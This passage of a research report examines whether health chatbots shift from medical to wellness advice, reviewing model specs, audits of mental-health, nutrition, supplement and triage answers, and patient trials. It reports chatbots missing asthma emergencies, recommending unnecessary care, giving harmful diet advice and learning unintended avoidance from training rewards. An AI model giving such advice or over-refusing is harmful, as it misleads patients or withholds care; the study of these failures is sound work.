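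Other raters judged whether the wellness coach had made a recommendation that could improve the user's health, wellness or knowledge, whereas OpenAI warns its general models against definitive medical advice. An expanded version of the coach also used "graceful punting", explaining why it couldn't answer a question and steering the user towards something it could do. Winslow and colleagues describe this for missing data, not for medical questions. If a wellness app did the same whenever someone asked about medicines, it would produce answer drift by design.

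Dedicated health products are not always more restricted than general ones. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* records that on November 24, 2026, OpenAI introduced healthcare configurations of its models for outside developers. These configurations can search an index of medical evidence and return findings with citations. Comparing the general and healthcare versions of one model would come close to the test of answer drift proposed earlier, although neither version would necessarily have FDA clearance.

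### How a written rule reaches an answer

After publishing a rule, a developer still has to get the model to follow it. The developer can train the model to imitate sample answers that follow the rule, or reinforce answers that human or automated graders score highly, as in the headache example. It can also place instructions before the conversation, in a system prompt that users usually don't see.

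Grading depends heavily on the instructions graders get. Median agreement among Google's raters was 0.05 without written guidelines and 0.75 with detailed ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A public phrase such as "definitive advice" leaves many questions to be settled in such guidelines, including whether giving the dose printed on the packet counts.

OpenAI acknowledges that a model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. For example, a model rewarded for not diagnosing people might instead learn to avoid naming drugs.

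### Changes towards more direct answers

Some of OpenAI's recent changes count against the drift hypothesis. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an update of March 3, 2026 that reduced unnecessary caveats and dead ends in ChatGPT's answers, though they do not mention health in particular. Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements* reports that a later model, GPT-5.5 Instant, became better at recognising urgent situations, explaining uncertainty and asking users for relevant context. Asking for context, such as which medicines someone takes, engages with the user's health instead of avoiding the subject.

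The rule on regulated advice seems to have changed little. Its wording was the same in April and October 2025, and OpenAI mentions no change to it in its summaries of the December 2025 and August 2026 updates. During that time, FDA sent WHOOP a warning letter and then widened the wellness policy. The rule's apparent stability is only weak evidence that FDA didn't influence OpenAI, because the agency's changes mainly concerned sensors and OpenAI could have adjusted its unpublished instructions.

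### Whether models follow the rules

*SpecEval* (2025) tested whether 16 models followed developers' published rules, using other models as judges. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored an average of 79% but did worse on regulated advice. Without a breakdown, it is unclear whether the model was too definite, left out disclaimers or refused too often, and each would imply something different about drift. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT.

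In March 2026 OpenAI published its own test suite to measure how well models follow the Spec (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). OpenAI reports that its models have broadly improved over time. But the suite uses a small number of examples to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible, so it can provide little evidence about any one health topic. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* finds significant gaps in the available evidence on how models behave and on what developers do to make them comply.

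## Tests of what chatbots recommend

A model may not follow its developer's rules, so audits provide better evidence on answer drift. An audit puts a fixed set of questions to one or more models and scores the answers. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) put mental health questions to 41 models from eight developers in August 2026 and collected 35,055 answers.

### Three kinds of asker

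The audit used 19 short cases. Seventeen describe conditions such as depression, panic disorder and anorexia, and two describe people who probably need no treatment, one recently bereaved and one stressed by a new job. Each case has three versions, in which a clinician describes a patient in the shorthand of medical notes, a relative describes a loved one in plain English, or the person describes themselves in casual, misspelt sentences. Each version ends with one of five questions. The open question asks only what the model would recommend, and the others ask about medicines, therapy, procedures or apps.

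Another model then listed every treatment each answer named. A treatment counted as recommended unless the answer advised against it. The model agreed with human coders on whether a treatment was recommended about as often as the coders agreed with each other.

Binge-eating disorder is a convenient test because the FDA has approved only one medicine for it, the stimulant lisdexamfetamine (brand name Vyvanse). The table shows how often the chatbots recommended the drug.

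| Question | Clinician | Caregiver | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would you recommend? | 92% | 36% | 18% |
| Are there any medications you would recommend? | 91% | 83% | 79% |

On the open question, 25 of the 41 models recommended the drug in all three answers to clinicians and in none of the three to patients. This partly fits answer drift, since the models moved away from a medicine when a patient asked for general advice. But most of them readily discussed the drug when a patient asked about medicines, and no answer to that question advised against it. A guardrail against all drug advice would have lowered the 79% as well.

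Lay people also got less detail. Answers to clinicians gave a dose in 70 of 240 mentions of the drug, but answers to patients and caregivers did so in only 4 of 265. Most mentions to lay people came with a reference to a prescriber instead. OpenAI's 2023 grading rubric failed any answer with a specific dose, which would encourage this pattern. However, a careful doctor writing to a stranger would probably leave out the dose too.

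In a second task, 29 of the models rated every option on a long list for the same cases, from −3 (clearly wrong or harmful) to +3 (an excellent choice). Twenty of them had never suggested lisdexamfetamine to patients in reply to the open question, yet on average they rated it +2.2 for patients and +2.0 for clinicians. The gap therefore doesn't arise because the models lack information about the drug or rate it lower for patients. The format might explain it, since the list names the drug and an informal description of overeating does not.

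Flathers and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the comparison. The clinician's version names the diagnosis for all 17 conditions, but the patient's version names it for only seven. For binge eating, the clinician gives the diagnosis, while the patient writes "I binge eat like 4 or 5 nights a week". The models may have been more likely to name a drug simply because the prompt included a diagnosis.

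The case about obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) partly tests whether naming the condition explains the difference in answers, because the patient names it and the caregiver does not. Doctors sometimes add one of two antipsychotics when the usual OCD drugs don't work well enough. Across the open and medication questions, 211 of 246 answers to clinicians mentioned these antipsychotics, compared with 47 of 246 to caregivers and 35 of 246 to patients. Naming OCD did not bring the patients' figure closer to the clinicians'. Who is asking, or the clinical style of the note, seems to matter apart from whether the condition is named, at least for second-choice drugs.

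Being slow to suggest lisdexamfetamine makes medical sense. The drug carries significant risks for people with bulimia, anorexia or bipolar disorder, and the models rated it below zero for all three. People with other eating disorders can also lose control of their eating, so a few typed lines may not be enough to tell the conditions apart.

If American device law shapes chatbots' answers, clinicians and patients should also get different ones, because the law's exclusion for software that supports doctors' decisions does not cover similar software for patients. Licensing rules and fear of lawsuits would lead to the same difference, because a clinician can check the advice and takes responsibility for the prescription. The binge-eating result is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

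Comparing developers is slightly more informative. All 41 models, including those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot in China and Mistral in France, advised lay people to consult a professional more often than they advised clinicians to. These companies have less reason than American ones to design their models around FDA rules. But they sell access to American customers and may have trained their models on text generated by American models, so American rules could still have influenced the advice their models give.

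### What patients heard instead

Flathers and colleagues measured movement away from medicines much better than movement towards wellness advice. They used a model to list the treatments in each answer and told it to ignore general advice and any coping exercises the answer taught, so advice to eat regular meals and get more sleep would not have been counted. Supplements were counted but had no rating list of their own. The researchers also wrote questions about self-directed change and self-medication but did not run them. Those questions would have come closest to testing for a lean towards wellness advice.

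About 95% of answers to patients and caregivers recommended consulting a professional, compared with 66% of answers to clinicians. In a sample of answers, human coders found such advice in 74% and the model detected it in 85%, so these figures may be a little high. Answers also often recommended therapy. Across the 17 conditions, the most common therapy appeared in a median of 84% of answers to the open and therapy questions, averaged over the three kinds of asker. A patient who was not told about a drug would therefore usually have been told about other professional care, rather than just directed to supplements.

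The models were more cautious about medicines than about apps, many of which are wellness products. The next table covers answers to patients only.

| Subject of the question | Advised consulting a professional | Said it was not a doctor or not qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 99.6% | 27.7% |
| Procedures | 97.2% | 16.3% |
| Therapy | 96.1% | 9.1% |
| Anything (open question) | 95.5% | 9.8% |
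| Apps | 87.3% | 5.8% |

This ordering fits FDA's categories fairly well, but it also fits an ordinary judgement about danger, since a psychiatric drug can do more harm than a meditation app. The answers about apps help to separate these explanations. Averaged over the three kinds of asker, models recommended a professional in 98.6% of these answers for anorexia but only 44.4% for adult attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Every version of the ADHD case names the diagnosis, while the patient and the caregiver in the anorexia case describe only weight loss, calorie counting and other signs. A model that had learned FDA's distinction would recommend a professional more often when someone named a disease, but these models did so less often. They seem to have responded to the danger of the condition, or to whether the person had already seen a clinician.

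When patients, relatives or clinicians asked about apps, the models recommended the meditation apps Headspace and Calm in all 19 cases. One of the two was the most common recommendation in seven cases, mostly where no app exists for the specific condition. The list of digital tools in the rating task also included prescription products, such as the insomnia treatment Somryst. But only 8% of answers about apps mentioned FDA, compared with 30% of answers about medicines, so most people who asked for an app would not have learned whether FDA had reviewed it.

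That is a weakness in the advice, but it isn't good evidence that the wellness exemption caused it. Headspace and Calm are famous and heavily advertised, so a model could have picked them up from its training text. Flathers and colleagues raise a similar possibility about drug names. Answers that mentioned the antidepressant sertraline included its brand name, Zoloft, 35% of the time for patients and 17% for clinicians. The difference could reflect marketing, or just that patients say "Zoloft".

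The models also rarely recommended the apps unless asked about them. In the new-job case, Headspace appeared in 84% of answers to the question about apps but in 6.5% of answers to the open question. When asked the open question, the models suggested an average of 1.6 treatments or resources for that case, compared with 11.8 across all cases. If the models generally promoted wellness products, they would surely have done so for the mildly stressed office worker in this case.

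The audit also cites a 2026 study in NEJM AI, which found that the care recommended by language models cost about three times as much as the care recommended by the patients' own physicians. This result is evidence against a broad shift toward recommending cheap self-care, though expensive advice can still be wrong.

### Nutrition, fitness and stem cells

Mental health cases barely touch on diet, exercise and supplements, but other audits have tested chatbots on these subjects and found a lot of poor advice. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026) summarises a study by Tiller and colleagues in BMJ Open. In February 2025, the researchers asked each of five chatbots 50 questions, ten on each of five subjects. They rated half of the 250 answers as problematic, meaning that someone who followed the answer without professional guidance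 could plausibly end up with an ineffective treatment or come to harm. They rated a fifth of all the answers as highly problematic.

The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. The researchers wrote the questions to push the models towards misinformation, so the overall rate of one half is probably too high for everyday questions. The models are also nearly two years old. The ranking of subjects is more useful than the overall rate, although some subjects may have had harder questions.

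A critic of the wellness exemption would predict the weak answers on nutrition and athletic performance, because companies have little regulatory reason to be careful about either. The same critic would predict careful answers on stem cells, because FDA requires approval for most stem cell treatments and has taken clinics to court for selling them without it. Models that had learned to be careful about regulated products should have handled stem cells about as well as vaccines, but they handled stem cells worse.

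Poor source text explains the ranking better. Governments, hospitals and charities have written a lot about vaccines and cancer, while clinics and sellers produce much of the online material about stem cells and sports nutrition. According to BMJ Group, chatbots draw on data that include social media and question-and-answer forums, and the scientific content in those data mostly excludes papers behind paywalls. Developers may also have worked harder on vaccines and cancer, where false information is notorious. Such a guardrail would be based on likely harm and have little to do with device law.

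Meta AI refused two of the 250 questions, one about anabolic steroids and one about alternative cancer treatments, and the other chatbots refused none. The remaining answers were confident and carried few caveats. Guardrails had little visible effect on answers in any of the five subjects, so it is hard to argue that guardrails on medicine were diverting users into wellness advice.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put 58 ordinary questions about vegetarian and vegan diets to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Doubao in May 2026 for a more recent audit, *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*. Five raters with training in clinical nutrition judged 47 of the 290 answers (16%) potentially harmful. The problems included unreliable sources of vitamin B12, uncontrolled amounts of iodine from seaweed or selenium from Brazil nuts, and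 advice on feeding infants or eating with kidney disease.

All 47 harmful answers came from 14 of the 58 questions. The five chatbots gave 70 answers to those 14 questions, and the raters flagged two-thirds of them. Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, gave harmful answers to all 14, including every question on which an American product did. This suggests that the cause lay in the questions or in shared source text more than in any one company's reading of American law.

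Many of the flagged answers were mostly correct but ambiguous at the point where a diet question became a medical one. For example, numbness after switching to a vegan diet can be a sign of B12 deficiency and needs a medical assessment. An answer that offers only food tips gives lifestyle advice when the person needs a referral, which is the harmful form of answer drift, whatever its cause. Such questions are common. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which a quarter of American adults had used AI for health information, and 59% of those who had done so in the previous month had asked about nutrition or exercise.

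Chatbots also give poor advice outside wellness subjects. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* summarises a physician-led red-teaming study (a deliberate search for failures) by Draelos and colleagues, who examined four older chatbots' answers to patients seeking medical advice. Between 21.6% (Claude) and 43.2% (Llama) of the answers were problematic, and between 5% and 13% were unsafe. The unsafe share is close to the 16% in the vegan audit, but the two teams tested different models and defined harm differently.

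*Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, an audit from November 2026, gives a milder result for questions about an injury to the cartilage and ligaments of the wrist. Eight of the 44 answers contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, but none was potentially harmful. Two of the products tested, Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash, had given potentially harmful answers about vegan diets. Bad advice about a wrist seldom endangers anyone, so the difference does not show that these products are safer on medicine than on nutrition.

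### Supplements

The fullest tests of supplement advice come from one team at the University of Tokyo, but the data are old. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine*, Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2025) tested Microsoft's Copilot as it was in the summer of 2023, when it was still called Bing Chat and had three response modes. They asked it in Japanese whether each of 30 popular supplements was effective against each of six conditions, including cancer, constipation and high blood pressure. Two physicians compared the answers with a Japanese government institute's reports on the research. The physicians judged from those reports that the supplement was effective in only three of the 180 combinations, including turmeric for joint pain.

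The team put the same questions to ChatGPT. *Validity and reliability of ChatGPT's responses on dietary supplements in Japan* (Liu, Okuhara and colleagues, 2026) reports results for GPT-4, also from the summer of 2023, and for GPT-4o, from September 2024.

| Chatbot | Called the supplement effective | Agreed with the physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot, creative mode (2023) | 29% | 36% |
| Copilot, balanced mode (2023) | 48% | 32% |
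| Copilot, precise mode (2023) | 45% | 32% |
| ChatGPT, GPT-4 (2023) | 11% | 56% |
| ChatGPT, GPT-4o (2024) | 10% | 59% |

Copilot was also built on GPT-4, so the 2023 results compare products with closely related models on the same questions in the same months. The main difference was that Copilot searched the web and based its answers on what it found. Nearly three-quarters of its 3,081 citations were to unverified sources, mostly blogs and other unregulated health websites. Copilot called supplements effective about three to four times as often as ChatGPT did. Microsoft had also given Copilot its own instructions and settings, so search may not explain the whole difference. Still, this comparison is the most direct evidence in these audits that source text can shift answers towards supplements.

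The results for individual conditions fit that explanation only roughly. Copilot was least accurate on constipation (19%), where it cited unregulated websites most, but it was nearly as inaccurate on high blood pressure (24%), where it cited them significantly less.

ChatGPT's accuracy of under 60% makes its errors seem more serious than they were. If the same three combinations counted as effective in both studies, at most 21 of GPT-4o's 74 errors could have involved the "effective" category, and the rest came from confusing supplements that do not work with those whose effects are uncertain. Neither version of ChatGPT often told people that a supplement would treat their disease, and only 6.7% of the answers contained neither a caution nor a suggestion to see a doctor.

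ChatGPT's phrasing was less reassuring. About four-fifths of its answers used expressions such as "may help". When asked whether garlic was effective against obesity, it listed "boosting metabolism" and "supporting healthy weight management" among the possible effects. Those phrases resemble the claims on American supplement labels, but the user had asked about a disease.

This style could come from supplement marketing in the training text or from real uncertainty in the research. The FDA's rules are unlikely to have directly shaped answers in Japanese to a Japanese user, though Japan has its own rules on what sellers may claim. No comparable test covers the models people use now, and both products have changed so much since then that the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

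### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

The most relevant test of a product close to the legal boundary comes from Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They gave ChatGPT Health 60 short cases, each in 16 variations, and asked it to rate how urgently the person needed care on four levels, from staying at home to going to an emergency department. Three physicians had set the correct levels using clinical guidelines.

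ChatGPT Health underestimated the emergency in 33 of 64 answers (52%) about two medical scenarios, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate set of textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 answers. Newspaper readers could easily take the 52% figure to apply to emergencies in general. ChatGPT Health apparently recognised the classic emergencies but missed danger that depended on how an illness was developing.

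ChatGPT Health also recommended more care than necessary in 65% of answers about people who could have stayed at home. It advised most of these people to book an appointment and none to go to an emergency department. It was too cautious in 95% of answers about non-urgent cases when it had no test results, and in 34% when it had them. For a patient with a sore throat, for instance, it usually advised seeing a doctor within a day or two, but when given a negative strep test, it always advised staying at home.

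A company that mainly feared lawsuits would want its product to send people to a doctor too often. ChatGPT Health did this in the mild cases, but it missed emergencies such as the asthma case, where a mistake could lead to a death and a large claim for damages. The missed emergencies therefore look like a failure of medical reasoning rather than a policy.

The answers also don't resemble FDA's template for wellness notices, which must not name a disease or give clinical thresholds. ChatGPT Health told one group of test patients that they had "a moderate asthma flare" and commented on the carbon dioxide in their blood. OpenAI probably didn't intend the product to stay within those limits, since it allowed such explanations. The product's disclaimer about diagnosis seems to have had little effect on what the model discussed.

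ChatGPT Health's crisis-line banner appeared inconsistently in tests. In one case, a 27-year-old had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 variations that described only the patient's symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 that also included normal laboratory results. In further tests, it appeared more reliably for a patient who had not settled on a method of suicide than for patients who had. No lawyer, regulator or doctor would have asked for this, which suggests that an odd pattern in a model's answers may be only a malfunction and not evidence of a motive.

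*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review from October 2026, found that other AI tools gave advice that was not urgent enough in 2% to 17.2% of assessments. Most of the patients in those assessments were not emergencies, so comparing these rates with the 52% figure does not show that ChatGPT Health is several times worse. Having to choose one of four levels may also have made ChatGPT Health look worse than it would in conversation, where it could tell someone with asthma to watch for particular signs and go to hospital if they appeared.

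### Disclaimers over time

Medical disclaimers have mostly disappeared from chatbots' answers, which suggests that developers don't rely on what their models say to keep their products outside device regulation. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to 17 models in early 2025, three times each, and looked for statements that the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice. The only model from 2022, GPT-3.5 Turbo, included one in 26.3% of its answers. The average was 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for those from 2024 and just under 1% for those from 2025.

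FDA's wellness policy hardly changed between 2019 and January 2026, so it cannot explain the decline in disclaimers, and the threat of lawsuits did not clearly lessen either. Better models are a more likely reason. In a parallel test with medical images, models that diagnosed more accurately tended to include fewer disclaimers. Developers may also have decided that a notice on the product page gives them enough legal cover without the model repeating it.

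The subjects that attracted disclaimers also fit poorly with the regulatory explanation. Across all years, disclaimers were most common in answers about symptoms and their treatment (14.1%) and about mental health (12.6%), and rarest in answers about the safety and interactions of medicines (2.5%). Flathers and colleagues, by contrast, found the most disclaimers when people asked about medicines. But the two studies' questions differ, because asking whether two drugs interact is a request for information, while asking which drug to take is a request for a recommendation. Models seem to add disclaimers when someone asks for a recommendation, which is closer to the licensing provision in OpenAI's rules than to FDA's list of diseases.

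Judging by the 2026 audit, disclaimers have continued to decline in newer models from several families. A statement that the model was not a doctor or not qualified appeared in 19% of answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.4% of those from Gemini 3.7 Flash. For the Chinese model Kimi, the figure fell from 23% in version K2.6 to 1% in K3. Some models still include disclaimers often, such as Qwen 3.5 Plus, at 91%. Flathers and colleagues found no clear pattern across all developers and generations.

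Although disclaimers became less common, the 2026 models advised nearly all lay users to see a doctor. Sharma and colleagues did not count this advice as a disclaimer. It is probably more useful to patients than a disclaimer, since it gives them a next step.

None of these audits asked the same models the same questions from users in several countries, or before and after a change in the rules. Of the two studies that measured disclaimers, one came before FDA's January 2026 guidance and one after, but their results aren't comparable. Nominally the same model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, included a disclaimer in 81% of its mental health answers in the first study and 13% in the second. Differences in the questions and scoring could easily hide any effect of the guidance.

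The 2026 audit also queried the models directly, without the instructions that companies add to their consumer products, so it would have missed a wellness app's instruction to avoid discussing drugs. The researchers plan to release all their questions and answers, so others could repeat the test inside such an app or from another country. They used American accounts, and 20% of the answers mentioned FDA, while less than 0.1% mentioned other national regulators. If answers to British accounts cited British regulators and still left out the doses included in answers to clinicians, FDA's rules would be a poor explanation for the omission.

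## Experiments with patients and the public

Audits show what models write, but not whether anyone acts on it. The best evidence on that comes from a trial that Chen and colleagues ran from June 2 to July 3, 2025. They gave some outpatients at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, a chatbot to consult before seeing a doctor.

### The Sichuan trial

A health-care AI start-up had adapted the chatbot from a general-purpose language model that Chen and colleagues do not name. It was presented as a medical AI assistant rather than a wellness product, with an opening screen that offered "medication guidance" above a note that the information was no substitute for professional advice.

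The researchers randomised doctors first, then patients. They assigned 117 of the 179 doctors who saw outpatients during the trial to an exposed group and the other 62 to an unexposed group. When patients booked online with an exposed doctor, a random half received a link to the chatbot, on average about a day before the visit. Patients of unexposed doctors never received one. The analysis covers 5,828 visits with a link, 5,838 visits to the same doctors without one, and 6,010 visits to unexposed doctors.

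Comparing visits to the same doctors controls for differences in the doctors' habits. But a doctor who met many chatbot users might have begun to treat every patient differently, which would have hidden part of the effect. Patients without a link received much the same care from exposed and unexposed doctors, so the exposed doctors apparently had not changed their general practice.

Patients used the linked chatbot before only 998 of the 5,828 visits (17.1%). Users were more likely than non-users to be young, male, employed and new to the hospital. Two-thirds of their messages described symptoms and asked for a cause.

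Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to score whether each reply recommended a test or treatment and whether it included a caution, such as a mention of a side effect or a warning against self-medication.

| Subject | Patients mentioned it | Chatbot mentioned it | Recommended without caution | Any caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tests | 8.5% | 58.2% | 94.5% | 3.3% |
| General medication | 11.4% | 58.9% | 19.1% | 69.7% |
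| Traditional Chinese medicine | 0.8% | 11.0% | 3.8% | 90.8% |
| Antibiotics | 0.1% | 18.2% | 7.8% | 87.6% |

The last two columns are shares of the replies that mentioned the subject, and "general medication" excludes antibiotics and traditional remedies.

Chen and colleagues describe this advice as steering patients away from medicines and towards tests. That description fits antibiotics and traditional remedies but is too strong for ordinary medicines. The chatbot brought up ordinary medicines about five times as often as patients did, and it recommended them, with or without a caution, in 63% of the replies that mentioned them. One printed reply suggests 10 mg of loratadine, an allergy drug, once a day, although the 2026 audit of mental health answers found that models rarely gave patients a dose.

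### What changed at the visit

The advice seems to have affected what doctors did. The next table shows the effect of offering the link and the estimated effect of using the chatbot.

| Outcome of the visit | Average rate | Effect of the offer | Estimated effect of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | 87% | −4.6 points | −27 points |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 18% | −2.2 points | −13 points |
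| Antibiotics | 13% | −1.5 points | −9 points |
| Any diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 points | +16 points |
| Return within two weeks | 16% | −1.2 points | −7 points |

The effect of the offer is an average over everyone who received a link, including the five in six who never used it. If the link made no difference to those people, the whole change came from the 17% who used the chatbot. Dividing 4.6 by 0.17 gives the 27-point figure for users.

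The 27-point fall among users assumes that the hospital's outreach affected patients only through their use of the chatbot. The hospital also sent a separate message encouraging patients to use it, and if that message alone prompted some people to question a prescription, the figure is too high. A fall that large would be remarkable, since more than four-fifths of the conversations consisted of one message and one reply. The 4.6-point figure doesn't need this assumption, because chance alone decided who received a link. The 27-point figure also describes only patients who open such a link, so it may not hold for older patients, who mostly ignored it.

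The changes were much larger for patients whose doctors said in a survey that medical knowledge patients bring from elsewhere is "very helpful". For these patients, the link reduced prescribing by about 10 points and raised testing by about 9, compared with 3.5 points and less than 1 for other doctors' patients. This suggests that patients repeated the chatbot's advice or asked for tests, and that some doctors agreed. Among the chatbot users who answered a survey, 81% said they had told the doctor about it.

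It is unclear whether patients were better off. Chinese hospitals are known to overprescribe antibiotics, so some of the missing prescriptions were probably unnecessary, though others may have been useful. Total spending did not change significantly. The fall in return visits was only marginally significant and could reflect either better care or less interest in returning. In a survey with a low response rate, 84.5% of patients with a link said they intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with about 90% of the others. Hospital records, however, showed no difference between the groups in how many bought their medicines or completed their tests.

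Chen and colleagues followed the same patients from October to December. Those who had received a link were still 1.6 points more likely to have a test at a visit, though this result was also only marginally significant. The difference in prescribing had disappeared.

### Whether fear of lawsuits explains the advice

Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to guardrails that developers built to limit their liability. A company could face a lawsuit over a drug it recommended, while the cost of an unnecessary blood test falls on the patient or the hospital.

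The trial cannot test this explanation, because the researchers randomised only access to the advice, and every patient with a link had the same chatbot with the same guardrails. The trial is therefore strong evidence that the chatbot changed patients' care, but weak evidence about why it gave the advice it did.

Ordinary medical caution would produce much the same pattern. A sensible doctor answering a stranger the day before an appointment would probably suggest a blood count, warn against leftover antibiotics and mention the side effects of anything else. Most common tests carry little risk, and the patient was about to see someone who could order them.

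Chen and colleagues' better argument comes from a comparison with other models. They put the patients' opening messages to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. All six recommended tests without caution in 92% to 99% of mentions, but medicines in 10% to 56%. The medical evidence is the same for every developer, so Chen and colleagues conclude that the strength of the caution reflects design choices.

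Differences in training text or writing style could also cause such variation, and a design choice could have reasons other than lawsuits. The two OpenAI models differed considerably, even though the same company made both and faced the same courts. Part of that gap came from the scoring. GPT-4o often wrote that "the doctor may prescribe" something, and the scoring counted this as a recommendation without caution.

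Liability explains the pattern better than the FDA's rules do. The FDA has no authority over a hospital in Sichuan, though its rules could have influenced the underlying model if an American company made it. The American definition of a medical device also covers diagnosis as well as treatment, so a developer trying to keep a model outside that definition would have reason to make it cautious about recommending scans and blood tests for suspected diseases. This chatbot recommended them freely.

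The results for traditional medicine also fit poorly with the drift hypothesis. The chatbot cautioned against herbal remedies without recommending them in 87% of mentions, compared with 25.5% for general medication. If models simply drifted from drugs towards alternative treatments, the chatbot should have recommended herbal remedies readily. Only about 130 replies mentioned traditional remedies, and the comparison with American supplements is imperfect because Chinese hospitals prescribe these remedies as medicines. Still, the results suggest that a model can be careful about drugs without being lenient about herbs.

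Chen and colleagues did not score advice on habits, so their results cannot rule out a drift towards diet, sleep or exercise. In one printed reply, about gout, the chatbot called lifestyle changes the first line of treatment, "rather than rushing to medication", which a critic of the wellness exemption might cite. But the same reply also gave the number of attacks and the uric acid level at which the patient should go to hospital to discuss drugs.

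To test the liability explanation directly, researchers could randomly assign patients to use a chatbot either with or without its guardrail on medicines. Comparing the two groups would show how much the guardrail changes care, but researchers would still need the developer's records to learn why the guardrail exists.

### Using a chatbot to judge symptoms

Unlike the Sichuan patients, who already had an appointment, many people consult a chatbot to decide whether they need one. Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested how well that works in a trial published in Nature Medicine in 2026. They gave 1,298 people in the UK short medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what sort of care to seek, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

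Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Some participants left out important details, and the models' replies often mixed good suggestions with bad ones.

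Most audits, like the first half of this experiment, give a complete description directly to the model. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, reviewed 19 studies and found that language models chose the right level of care 57.8% to 76.0% of the time, compared with 47.3% to 62.4% for laypeople. The Oxford trial shows that this advantage can disappear when a layperson has to describe the problem and interpret the answer.

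This makes answer drift harder to detect in real conversations. Someone might mention a headache but not the accompanying blurred vision, and the model might reasonably suggest rest and water. The transcript would appear to show lifestyle advice replacing a referral, even though no guardrail or regulation had influenced the answer. The models in the trial are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions, so the exact percentages probably no longer apply.

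### Whether people follow everyday advice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, had 2,302 people in a representative British sample talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice.

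That figure is less striking given that 59.5% of the control group, who had only chatted about hobbies, also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, and nobody checked what they had done. Still, the 16-point difference between the randomised groups is hard to dismiss, and 62% of people with very severe problems reported following the advice.

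The advice was mostly non-technical and the participants were not recruited as patients, so under FDA's distinction the study is closer to wellness than to medicine. It suggests that people will readily try a new bedtime or a walk, but it doesn't show that anyone would do so instead of taking a drug or seeing a doctor, which is the harm answer drift would cause.

Luettgau and colleagues also varied the model's instructions, which the Sichuan trial did not. Safety-oriented instructions made GPT-4o offer slightly fewer suggestions, but people followed its advice about as often. Giving the model personal details, such as the participant's answers to earlier questionnaires, raised the rate at which people followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Products that connect to medical records hold far more personal information, so their advice may be more persuasive.

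Following the advice brought little visible benefit. At the follow-up, people who had discussed a problem reported no greater improvement in well-being than people who had discussed hobbies. Serious harm was also rare, but the researchers had added a filter that replaced potentially harmful messages before participants saw them. The filter replaced only 0.09% of the model's messages.

A trial of a diet chatbot gave similarly modest results. Li, Balloccu and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Can't Help*, followed 81 people for seven weeks as they recorded their meals in a calorie-counting app. One group received fixed, rule-based messages about their food diaries. A second group received those messages after a language model had reworded them to be more engaging. A third group received the reworded messages and could also ask a model for nutritional counselling, which included comfort and suggestions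 for problems such as stress eating.

The language models made no consistent difference to diet, mood or use of the chatbot. Only two of the 33 comparisons between groups were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce. People with access to counselling improved more on their carbohydrate targets than the group with reworded messages. They also used the chatbot on more days than the group with fixed messages, perhaps because it prompted them to ask for counselling every Friday.

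Some participants found the counselling generic or even counterproductive. One objected to the message "snacking can be a way to fuel your body", which might encourage the habit the person wanted to break. Such a sentence is hard to prove wrong, as is "for your brain" on a bottle of Prevagen. Participants also wanted meal recommendations, which Li and colleagues had excluded for safety reasons. Here caution made advice on food vaguer, which is different from pushing a model towards food and away from drugs.

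The trial was small, every group had some kind of chatbot, and the model, Llama 3 8B, was far weaker than the models people use now. A better model with access to the food diaries might do more. For now, the result is a reason not to assume that a chatbot's diet tips will improve anyone's diet, even if they seem sound. If they don't, a patient who gets tips in place of an effective medicine misses the medicine's benefit, even when the tips are harmless.

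### Labels and disclaimers on AI advice

Companies rely on disclaimers to keep their products from being regulated as medical products, but a disclaimer protects users only if they read it and change what they do. *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* (König, Podszun and colleagues, 2026) tested a related kind of notice, which told readers that ChatGPT had written a text. In the study, 774 German adults each read a short text about diets, supplements or snacks. ChatGPT had written all the texts, but only a random half of the readers saw the notice.

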